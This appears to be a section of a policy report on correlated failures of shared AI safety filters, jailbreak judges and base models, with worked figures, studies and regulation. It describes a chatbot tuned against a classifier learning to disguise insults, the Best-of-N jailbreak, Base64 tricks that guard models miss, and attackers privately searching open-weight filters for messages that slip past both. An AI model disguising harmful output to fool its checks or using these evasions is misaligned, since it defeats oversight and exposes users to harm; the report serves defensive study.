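Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 60 contain open insults and 40 contain veiled ones that only make sense with some background knowledge. The classifier catches every open insult and no veiled ones. The developer then tunes the chatbot until the classifier flags nothing. In the last column, tuning has also taught the chatbot to put half of its open insults in veiled form:

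| Answers per 1,000 | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning, with some insults disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Veiled insults | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Flagged by the same classifier | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged by a separate judge that catches half of each kind | 50 | 20 | 35 |

The classifier now finds no insults in the chatbot's output. Nobody has changed the classifier, but its miss rate has risen from 40% to 100% because tuning removed only the insults it could catch. A miss rate measured before tuning is therefore a poor guide to how well the classifier will work on the model that people will use. The separate judge is mediocre, but it still detects some of the remaining insults because it doesn't miss the same ones.

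If ten companies tune their chatbots to a classifier that misses veiled insults, the chatbots will all keep producing them, even if they share no parameters or training data.

Perspective's weaknesses fit this pattern. It tended to miss implicit hate speech, and it flagged too much African American English and writing by and about LGBTQ people. Filtering with it removes more of that harmless writing from training data, and testing the finished model with the same classifier won't reveal the loss. Hartmann and colleagues base their account of this loop on published methods and earlier studies, not on a measurement of how much harm it caused. A direct test would have people grade models that developers trained on Perspective-filtered data or tuned with Perspective.

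### Automatic judges of jailbreak tests

Researchers who test jailbreaks now often use a language model to judge whether an attack worked. Unlike in the Perspective era, they can choose among several judges, and some have open weights, so researchers can keep using the same version. But the same model can still be used both as a filter in products and as a judge in research, as Llama Guard 3 is. If a product blocks every answer that Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe, and a tester grades the remaining answers with Llama Guard 3 on the same settings, the tester will count no successful jailbreaks, no matter how many harmful answers got through.

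*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right slightly more than half the time on average.

This test was unusually hard because people labeled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which left out most plain refusals. They considered 1,437 of those 6,642 answers (22%) harmful. The results therefore show how often StrongREJECT raises false alarms but not how much harm it misses, which is the error that would hide a blind spot. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found in a small check that the HarmBench judge matched human labels 82% of the time on one set of answers and 90% on another. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same judge's accuracy was as low as 45% for one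 combination of model and attack, so a judge that does well in one study may be close to useless in another.

False alarms also inflate the scores of attacks that are good at triggering them. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them, so each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. Against one small model it looked like the most effective attack, but it ranked last after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

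Using several judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. One judge was right only 17% of the time when the other three had all mislabelled an answer. Guessing would be right about half the time, so something about those answers led the judges to make the same mistake.

### A faulty update to shared security software

Perspective's customers had months to prepare for its closure, but a shared safeguard can also fail without warning. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It still caused worldwide disruption, because many of those computers belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations that millions of people rely on.

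CrowdStrike found that the update made its program read a 21st input value when it had received only 20, and that reading outside the available memory crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that hadn't yet installed it, but staff had to repair many of the others by hand.

The failure of a hosted safety classifier would probably be less destructive than CrowdStrike's. CrowdStrike's program ran in the core of the operating system, so its fault took down the whole computer. A broken classifier affects only the products that call it. The supplier can also restore a hosted classifier for everyone at once, and nobody could break every self-hosted copy of an open classifier in one morning.

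The comparison is also too reassuring in one way, because people notice when a computer crashes. A product that lets messages through when its filter doesn't respond in time, as Cloudflare's firewall can, still seems to work normally.

### A base model withdrawn in an evening

Governments can take a shared model away too. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026) published a log from a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got a normal reply just before 10 p.m. Eastern and, a minute later, an error message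 recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every customer therefore lost access because of a jailbreak that worked on one product, including customers whose own safeguards might have stopped it. This kind of joint failure can happen even if the jailbreak doesn't work on other products.

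Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. The ban probably did less damage than a ban on an established model would have, because few products can have depended on Fable 5, which was three days old, and Anthropic's other models kept working.

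Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The company gave no figure for the extra false alarms. Customers had all lost the model at the same time, and they all got it back with the stricter filter.

A deployer that keeps a second supplier in case it loses a model can still lose both at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to other companies that use the centre. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. If there was one,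 a deployer that bought models from two companies could still have depended on a single computing centre.

### Changes that deployers don't see

Willison's script detected the loss of Fable 5 within a minute, but a bug that only made some answers worse lasted much longer. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's notice that the bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025. Anthropic later admitted that it had taken too long to notice this and related problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

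Changes in a safety filter are easier to notice if they block too much. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* reported that a May 2025 update to Google's Gemini appeared to stop developers' safety settings from working, and that apps for survivors of sexual violence no longer functioned properly. A developer complained in the forum thread *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* that Google had silently redirected a model name with a date in it to a newer model. Deployers who had chosen that name to avoid unexpected changes got the new behaviour anyway, and found out because their apps broke. If the update had let more abuse through instead, the people sending it would have had no reason to complain.

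A deployer's own statistics may not reveal such a change either. Suppose a product receives 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them harmful. Its filter catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless messages, so it blocks

90 + 198 = 288

messages a day. An update then makes the filter miss twice as many harmful messages and raises its false alarm rate to 2.1%. It now blocks

80 + 208 = 288

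The total is unchanged, but 20 harmful messages a day get through instead of 10. If 100 similar products use the filter, the combined number rises from 1,000 to 2,000 a day, while each product's chart of the total shows no change.

Deployers can catch some of these changes by regularly sending the filter the same set of messages. Since the messages stay the same, a lasting shift in the results must come from the filter or its settings. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set like this for leaderboards that use hosted classifiers. A control set reveals changes only for the kinds of message it contains, so a deployer whose set has no Polish messages wouldn't notice if the filter got worse at Polish.

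## Proposals to make models and safeguards more diverse

A deployer can protect itself against a flaw in one filter by adding another that fails on different messages. Makers of safety-critical software had the same idea decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million.

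### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two US universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

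Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. In one task, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those cases. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so they didn't come from one department's teaching. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, which is item difficulty again.

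Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses those critics of describing it inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed the same test on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

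Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failed tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average would have been about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting one program that more thorough testing might have removed.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that the problem is returning in a worse form because developers now use AI to write software, defend it and test it. If one family of models does all three jobs, the tester may overlook the flaws that the writer tends to make. Ghanem proposes comparing how often the tester misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted by someone else. A tester that misses 30% of the writer's flaws and 10% of the planted ones has a ratio of 3, while an independent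 tester would have a ratio of 1. Ghanem presents the claim as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured this across all three jobs.

### Buying from several suppliers

The most obvious proposal is for deployers to use models from different companies. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that used language models to choose applicants for interview, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. If all 20 used the same model and job description, the same 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If the firms' rankings were independent, 0.3% would get none.

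Using different suppliers helped a great deal in this simulation, but still left far more people without an interview than independent decisions would have. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% may not all be error.

Results for software are similar. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

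Ghanem prefers to add checks that don't rely on a trained model, where they exist, because a different supplier's name is weak evidence of independence. For example, all the guard models in the *TRACE* tests had trouble with Base64, but an ordinary program can decode it before the filter reads the message. Such a program doesn't have a guard model's blind spots, but it handles only the trick it was written for.

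Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* also recommends rule-based checks and human review. Human reviewers can lose their independence too, however. Ghanem points out that people who see the machine's verdict first tend to adopt its assumptions, so a bank's reviewers should judge a message before they see the filter's label.

Each extra supplier adds expense, some delay and another system to understand. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) says that decision-makers end up sharing systems partly because they lack the resources to build their own. A large bank can pay for three filters, but a forum run by volunteers may struggle to maintain one. A supplier that ran several filters as an ensemble could spread the cost across its customers.

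### Choosing a second filter by what it catches

A deployer that can afford a second filter might simply buy the one with the next-lowest miss rate. This can be a mistake. Suppose a bank already uses classifier A, which misses 5% of harmful messages. Classifier B misses 10%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with A's. Classifier C misses 15%, with a correlation of only 0.1. If the bank blocks any message that either filter flags, the share of harmful messages that gets past both is

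A with B: (0.05 × 0.10) + 0.6 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 4.4%

A with C: (0.05 × 0.15) + 0.1 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 1.5%

Out of 1,000 harmful messages, filter A misses 50. Filter B catches only about 6 of those 50, while filter C catches about 35, so C is the better addition to A even though it is weaker than B on its own.

C stays ahead as long as its correlation with A is below 0.47. It is uncertain whether real filters differ that much. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five language models on 500 calculation problems and found that the correlations between which problems they got right ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. At 0.38, A and C together would miss 3.7%, and C would lose most of its advantage. However, those were general models doing arithmetic, and filters with different policies may be less correlated.

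The bank can find out by running the candidates on the same labelled messages and counting the harmful messages that both candidates in each pair miss. The test set needs many harmful messages. With 100, the bank would expect about four joint misses for A with B and one or two for A with C, a difference that chance could hide. With 1,000, it would expect 44 and 15.

Tieman and Markou's method for comparing how models write could narrow down the candidates, but it can't replace this test. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity in meaning, they found an average correlation of only −0.22 between how differently two models write and their shared errors, where −1 would be a perfect link. Choosing models whose answers differ in meaning could even backfire, because among pairs whose writing differed equally, those with less similar meanings tended to share more errors.

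**False refusals.** C's smaller overlap with A also increases false refusals. Suppose A, B and C each wrongly flag 2% of harmless messages, and these errors have the same correlations as their misses. A with B blocks 2.8% of harmless messages, and A with C blocks 3.8%. If the bank receives 9,900 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones a day, choosing C over B stops about three more harmful messages and blocks about 97 more harmless ones. This may be worthwhile if the harm is serious, but B or no second filter would probably be better for a shop's chatbot. The false refusal rate in real stacks can be much higher, as the seven-safeguard experiment showed.

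**Weaker alternatives.** C is useful as a second filter, but a deployer that replaced A with C would miss three times as much. This matters for proposals to spread deployers across different filters, because somebody has to use the weaker one:

| | All deployers use A | Half use A, half use C |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 5% | 10% |
| Harmful messages that get through everywhere | 5% | 1.5% |
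| Harmful messages that get through somewhere | 5% | 18.5% |

Someone looking for weapon instructions needs only one chatbot to answer, so the mixed market is nearly four times as useful to them. Using both A and C in every product avoids this problem, but every product would then have the same two filters.

### Adding chance to decisions

Another proposal keeps the shared model but makes some of its decisions random. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply this to jobs, medical treatment and other scarce goods. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's idea that a patient with a slightly weaker claim to a kidney should still have some chance of getting it. A lottery can give people chances in proportion to the strength of their claims. Random choices also stop many organisations from repeating the same mistake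 about the same person.

A lottery among all patients could give a kidney to someone with a 1% chance of survival instead of someone with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest using lotteries only for close cases. For example, if 1,000 people apply for 250 interviews, the top 125 get one automatically. The next 250 people enter a weighted lottery for the other 125 places.

In one simulation by Jain and colleagues, a lottery lowered the expected share of successful choices by about two percentage points. It also reduced the share of people whom every organisation rejected by more than 20% when there were more than two organisations. In another simulation, they used Swiss unemployment records to model choosing people for help with finding work. The same kind of lottery reduced the share of places going to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year by only 0.8 percentage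 points.

A more precise version uses chance only where the model is unsure. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model on random halves of the data. People selected by all 11 versions got a place, while those selected by only some entered a lottery, with better odds the more versions had selected them. For one type of model, this led to a loss of 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for an equal amount of randomness near the cut-off.

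Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm can be random too, so randomness isn't a reason to prefer separate ones. They also doubt that passing a first screening is worth much to people who don't end up getting the job. If firms randomise a shared algorithm, each needs its own random draw. If the supplier drew once and sent the result to all of them, every firm would reject the same applicants.

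Randomisation is poorly suited to safety filters. Jain and colleagues wouldn't use it in criminal trials, because each case has to be judged on its own facts rather than against other cases. A filter also judges each message on its own, since it has no fixed number to accept. Attackers can also try again. If a randomised filter lets a borderline harmful message through 20% of the time, someone who sends it ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once. Giving identical messages the same result wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker could change a word to get a new draw.

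### Training models to fail differently

Developers could instead try to train models that make different mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen and colleagues study how far this is possible with only one dataset. In their setup, a developer uses the dataset to train k yes-or-no classifiers, one for each of k organisations. Each classifier must be accurate by itself, and the developer tries to make it unlikely that all k are wrong about the same person.

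If each of the k classifiers were trained on its own fresh dataset, their errors would be independent. If each had probability q of being wrong about a given person, all k would be wrong with probability qᵏ. How close the developer can get to this with one dataset depends on where the errors come from.

Training more classifiers won't correct errors that come from the data, such as those that arise when a whole group is missing from it. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the highest acceptable chance that all the classifiers are wrong. Lowering that chance from 1% to 0.01% doubles this minimum.

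Other errors come from chance in the training itself, such as the random numbers a model starts with. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Here, retraining on the same data with a new seed can correct the mistake. The main theorem gives a condition under which this works. Suppose a developer trains twice with the same seed but on two different samples of people. If the two classifiers disagree about a given person with probability at most ρ, and q is below one half, then

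chance that all k are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the datasets the developer might have drawn.

The condition requires consistency in order to get variety. If changing the data hardly affects a classifier's answer, whether that answer is wrong depends mostly on the seed. Most seeds give the right answer when q is small, and each new seed is an independent draw, so as seeds are added it becomes less likely that all of them give the wrong answer.

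With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, the formula gives 0.2ᵏ, so three classifiers would all be wrong at most 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.0125% if their errors were independent. This bound holds for at least 90% of datasets, with no guarantee for the rest.

The data needed to meet the condition also grows roughly with 1/ρ² or faster, and 1/ρ² is 10,000 in this example. Training k classifiers on k separate datasets takes only k times as much data and makes their errors fully independent. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate data unless the developer needs the consistency for some other reason.

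When a dataset can't be enlarged, splitting it between two classifiers may also help. Each may be less accurate than a single classifier trained on all the data, but both may be wrong about the same person less often than the single classifier would be wrong. Cohen and colleagues draw this from an earlier proof, which assumes that one of the rules the classifiers can learn is always right. That assumption is doubtful for safety filters, because people disagree about real safety labels.

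A shared base model adds another source of joint failure. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of having a certain blind spot. Any filter built on a model with the blind spot misses half of the affected messages, and other filters miss none. Each filter then has an average miss rate of 5%. The chance that three filters all miss an affected message is

one shared base model: 0.1 × 0.5³ = 1.25%

three independently trained base models: 0.05³ = 0.0125%

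Sharing the base model makes joint failure 100 times as likely, even though the developers do everything else separately. Using different random seeds in later training helps a little, because a filter built on the faulty base still catches half of the messages in the base's blind spot. It wouldn't help if every filter built on that base missed all of those messages.

These are mathematical results about simple classifiers, and Cohen and colleagues leave models that generate text to future work. They also caution that variety for its own sake may only add wrong answers. For example, a filter that flags messages at random would differ from other filters but be useless.

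Developers can also encourage variety inside one model. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) argues that ordinary training makes parallel parts of a model more alike unless something counteracts this. It compares their errors to shares that may all fall together, and uses variety among the parts to reduce invented facts. Doing the same across companies would be harder, because a developer has to know what a rival's filter misses before training one to catch it, and suppliers have little reason to share that information.

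### Varying copies of one system

The cheapest way to add variety would be to alter copies of a single system automatically. Rearranging each copy in memory, as the Air Force workshop recommended, wouldn't change a classifier's answers. Changing the instructions or the programming language changes more, though perhaps not the mistakes. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, there were 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, and in 81 of them both programs failed exactly the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found that the gain from voting depended much more on which models wrote the programs than on the language or the instructions.

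Both experiments concern programs, so they are only indirect evidence about filters. A supplier could test the idea directly by training ten copies of its filter with different seeds and counting the harmful messages that all ten miss. If that number is close to the number that one copy misses, the misses are probably caused by the data, the policy or the base model, and more copies won't help.

### Attackers and updates

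A deployer that measures how often two filters miss the same inputs can't rely on the figure for long. Ghanem stresses that independence is a property of a pair of systems on a particular mix of inputs, and that deployers should measure it again whenever a supplier updates a model. If a bank uses two hosted filters, either supplier can change the result without telling the bank.

Attackers change the mix of inputs on purpose. The 1.5% that gets past A and C is an average over the bank's test messages, or about 150 out of 10,000. An attacker needs to find only one of those 150 and can then send it repeatedly. If both filters have open weights, the attacker can search on a private computer, and the bank won't see the failed attempts. As the seven-safeguard experiment suggests, a pair chosen for one kind of attack may be the wrong pair for the next. To keep its choice current, a bank would need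 a steady supply of new attacks to test against, which few deployers can produce on their own.

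## Proposals for independent testing and supervision of shared suppliers

An outside tester could write new attacks once and try them on many companies' products. This would spread the cost and show whether the products fail on the same messages, which no deployer can measure alone. A bank can audit its own chatbot to learn how often it fails, but it can't test other banks' chatbots and usually doesn't know which models they use.

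### What an ordinary audit leaves out

New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to get an independent bias audit every year. The blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture* (elmerdata, 2026) points out that such an audit checks whether a tool treats groups differently, but not how many employers use it. A tool could pass at every employer and still reject the same people at all of them. No employer could discover this alone, since it depends on what the others have bought.

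Enforcement is also weak. According to elmerdata, the city's enforcement department found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Bommasani and colleagues, who studied the hiring company pymetrics, add that employers have some discretion over whether the law applies to them.

Auditing the supplier instead of each employer isn't enough. A supplier that recommended only men for doctors' jobs and only women for nurses' jobs could still recommend equal numbers of men and women overall. The pymetrics study therefore recommends measuring discrimination separately for each position. New York's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from many employers, which would hide such differences. Similarly, a filter supplier's average miss rate could hide a much higher rate among customers who serve Polish speakers.

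### Testing many products together

To find joint failures, a tester has to send the same messages to every product in a model pool and record each result. Unlike a list of separate miss rates, those records would also let the tester estimate systemic adversarial robustness, which reflects how few attacks can break a chosen share of the pool.

The tester also needs to know how many deployers use each product. Bommasani and colleagues' second recommendation calls for closer surveillance of the job market. In it, they warn that standard measures of market concentration are a poor guide to how often the same people are rejected everywhere. Models from different suppliers can reject the same people, and a single supplier's models can differ in whom they reject.

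A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. In a large market, this is also the chance that two randomly chosen customers share a supplier. Suppose one filter serves everyone until three rivals arrive, and each of the four then has a quarter of the market. The index falls from 1 to 0.25. If every filter misses 10% of harmful messages, the chance that two random deployers both miss a given message falls from 10% to

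(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 1%) = 3.25%

if the filters miss messages independently. If their misses have a correlation of 0.8, two different filters both miss 8.2% of messages, and the result is

(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 8.2%) = 8.65%

The index is 0.25 in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at market shares would see a large improvement where there was hardly any.

US agencies aren't well placed to collect data on job applicants whom every employer rejects. They can investigate discrimination by race, age or gender, but these applicants may have none of those in common. Employers' annual reports contain only anonymous totals, so nobody can use them to follow one applicant from employer to employer. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain suppliers' records, which often include the results of many applications by the same person.

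The third recommendation is to monitor monoculture itself as well as its effects. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from one supplier, HireVue. A long outage at HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers. Monoculture could also weaken competition for workers, for example if rival employers pool their data to train one supplier's algorithm.

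### Disclosing shared parts

Nobody can test every combination, so testers need to know which products are likely to fail together. Suppliers could help by disclosing each product's base model, training datasets and any teacher models. Hugging Face's records include some of these details, but they depend on what uploaders choose to enter. Suppliers of closed models may regard the information as a trade secret.

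Disclosure has to cover a vendor's own suppliers as well as the vendor. Drawing on the work of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the trade publication A-Team Insight concludes that firms should also check their suppliers' suppliers. For example, a bank that buys Cloudflare's firewall has a contract with Cloudflare, but Meta makes the classifier that screens prompts from the bank's customers.

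A list of shared components shows whom to warn when someone finds a flaw in one of them. It is less reliable for predicting which systems will make the same mistakes, so it can't replace testing.

### Warning everyone who is affected

Software researchers often report a flaw privately to the developer, who prepares a repair before anyone publishes the details. This is called coordinated disclosure. When the flaw is in a shared classifier, many more people need to know. A flaw in Llama Guard 3 concerns Meta, Cloudflare, every deployer with its own copy, and the developers who trained their own models on its outputs.

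The right time to publish a flaw in a shared classifier depends on how deployers get the classifier. The supplier of a hosted filter can repair it first and publish afterwards. If the weights are open, publishing endangers deployers who are slow to update, but without publication they have no reason to hurry. The delay before publication may also have to be much shorter than in the past. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, that the time between a first attack and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours. But the ESRB (2026) also recognises that firms have to apply urgent patches without breaking their own systems.

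Pooling incident reports across deployers could reveal flaws that no single deployer would notice. Suppose a product normally gets one complaint a month about harmful content, and a faulty update to its filter doubles that rate. One deployer would learn almost nothing from its own complaints, because two or more arrive by chance in about a quarter of ordinary months. Across 100 such deployers, the expected monthly total rises from 100 to 200, and chance alone would almost never push it above 140. But an authority can add up the right complaints only if each report names the filter and its version. A rule that required reports only of serious incidents would miss this pattern.

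### Access for researchers

The fourth recommendation from the pymetrics study is that legislators consider requiring suppliers to give researchers access. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues had an agreement under which pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto their research.

An earlier study, funded by pymetrics, shows why the kind of access matters. Outside researchers inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid large gaps in selection rates between groups. The two studies' findings can both be correct, because a model can meet such a constraint in training and still produce gaps among real applicants. But the researchers couldn't learn from inspecting the models what happened to people who applied to several employers.

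Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will discourage other suppliers from sharing data voluntarily, which would strengthen the case for a legal duty to share it. Records from safety filters would be harder to share than game scores because they contain people's private messages.

### Warnings from financial supervisors and an insurer

Financial supervisors have paid particular attention to shared suppliers. The Financial Stability Board warned in 2024 that dependence on specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models could increase systemic risk. The Bank for International Settlements summary *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* identifies limited data on the use of AI as one of the two main obstacles to monitoring this risk.

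The FSB (2025) later proposed indicators for this monitoring. Its case study of AI suppliers covers how critical a service is, how concentrated its supply is and how easily customers could replace it. These criteria are good for assessing the risk of outages but less useful for shared mistakes, because a bank that can change filters in a day looks safe even if the old and new filters miss the same messages.

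In June 2026, the FSB published 12 draft "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that they cover supply-chain concentration and business continuity plans. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August about the risks of the most advanced models and called on financial institutions to ensure that their critical suppliers are resilient (FSB, 2026).

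The European Central Bank (ECB) made a similar argument in a study it published on 18 November 2026, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that financial firms can face common risks from the same technology even if they use it for different tasks. A bank that uses a model for credit scoring may thus share risks with a fund that uses it for research. The study calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), in which the study appeared, also warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers".

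The evidence for dependence is stronger than the evidence for joint failure. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reported that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside supplier, but that figure doesn't show how many banks each incident affected. The clearest example is the loss of Anthropic's two models in June, which ECB president Christine Lagarde discussed in her speech *Where AI risks meet* (2026). The Brussels Times reported that when Europe regained access to the general-use model weeks later, the other was still open only to organisations that the US administration had vetted.

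The University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announced a report, written with Zurich Insurance Group, on how seemingly independent AI systems can share underlying weaknesses. Failures could therefore spread across many businesses and even whole industries. Zurich has good reason to study the risk carefully because a joint failure could bring it many claims at once, but it could also gain if worried companies buy more cover. Kim and colleagues provide separate evidence of hidden common weaknesses, having found the same wrong answers in models from unrelated companies.

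### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" mostly for the dangers of a single powerful model. It defines the term as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market that can spread widely through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

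Small safety classifiers fall far below that line. A common estimate of training calculations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on which it built Llama Guard 3, on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

This is about 7% of the threshold, and the figure would be the same if every bank in Europe used the filter. A classifier that can only return labels may not count as a general-purpose model.

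The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This threshold comes closer to counting deployers, but people who download open weights may never register.

For finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and looks directly at shared suppliers. The main provisions of the two laws differ in how far they address joint failure:

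| Provision | What it examines | Use against joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: testing and risk reduction for the most capable models | One company's model | Indirect, because a safer model helps everyone who uses it |
| AI Act: reports of serious incidents | Incidents involving one model | Partial, because the EU's AI Office could compare reports |
| AI Act: information for companies that build on a model | The model's abilities and limits | Partial, because it helps to trace shared parts |
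| DORA: registers of technology contracts | Each financial firm's suppliers | Direct, because supervisors can see which firms share a supplier |
| DORA: oversight of critical suppliers | Suppliers whose failure would disrupt many firms | Direct, but mainly for outages and security |

None of these provisions requires anyone to run the same harmful messages through many companies' products. The AI Act also exempts providers of many open models from the duty to inform companies that build on those models, unless the models pose systemic risk. DORA's registers can also miss free filters, because a bank that downloads one may have no service contract to list.

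EU supervisors published DORA's first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. The list has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. The supervisors can still oversee some AI services through the cloud companies that host them.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which probably include hiring algorithms like those of pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues say these rules take effect on 2 August 2026, although in November 2025 the Commission had proposed delaying them.

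Britain has its own regime for suppliers critical to the financial sector. Raconteur reports that members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium attributed supplier concentration to the nature of AI supply, especially in models and computing, where alternatives can be scarce. If so, supervisors may have to manage dependence on a few suppliers because they can't quickly create more.

### Whether testers are independent of one another

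Independent testing usually means the tester doesn't work for the supplier. Two such testers can still miss the same flaws if they use the same public benchmark, have the same automatic judge grade the answers, or generate their attacks with the same base model. Judges tend to favour models similar to themselves, and all four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes made the same mistake.

Shared blind spots can also make testing look more complete than it is. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Testers can estimate the number of flaws in a product in the same way:

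estimated flaws = (found by first tester × found by second tester) / (found by both)

Suppose a filter has 100 flaws, and two testers use the same benchmark, which covers only 50 of them. Each tester independently finds 40 of those 50, and 32 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. Together the testers have found 48 flaws, so they seem to have found nearly all of them, but 52 remain. A third tester with the same benchmark would increase confidence in the estimate without finding any of the 50 flaws outside the benchmark.

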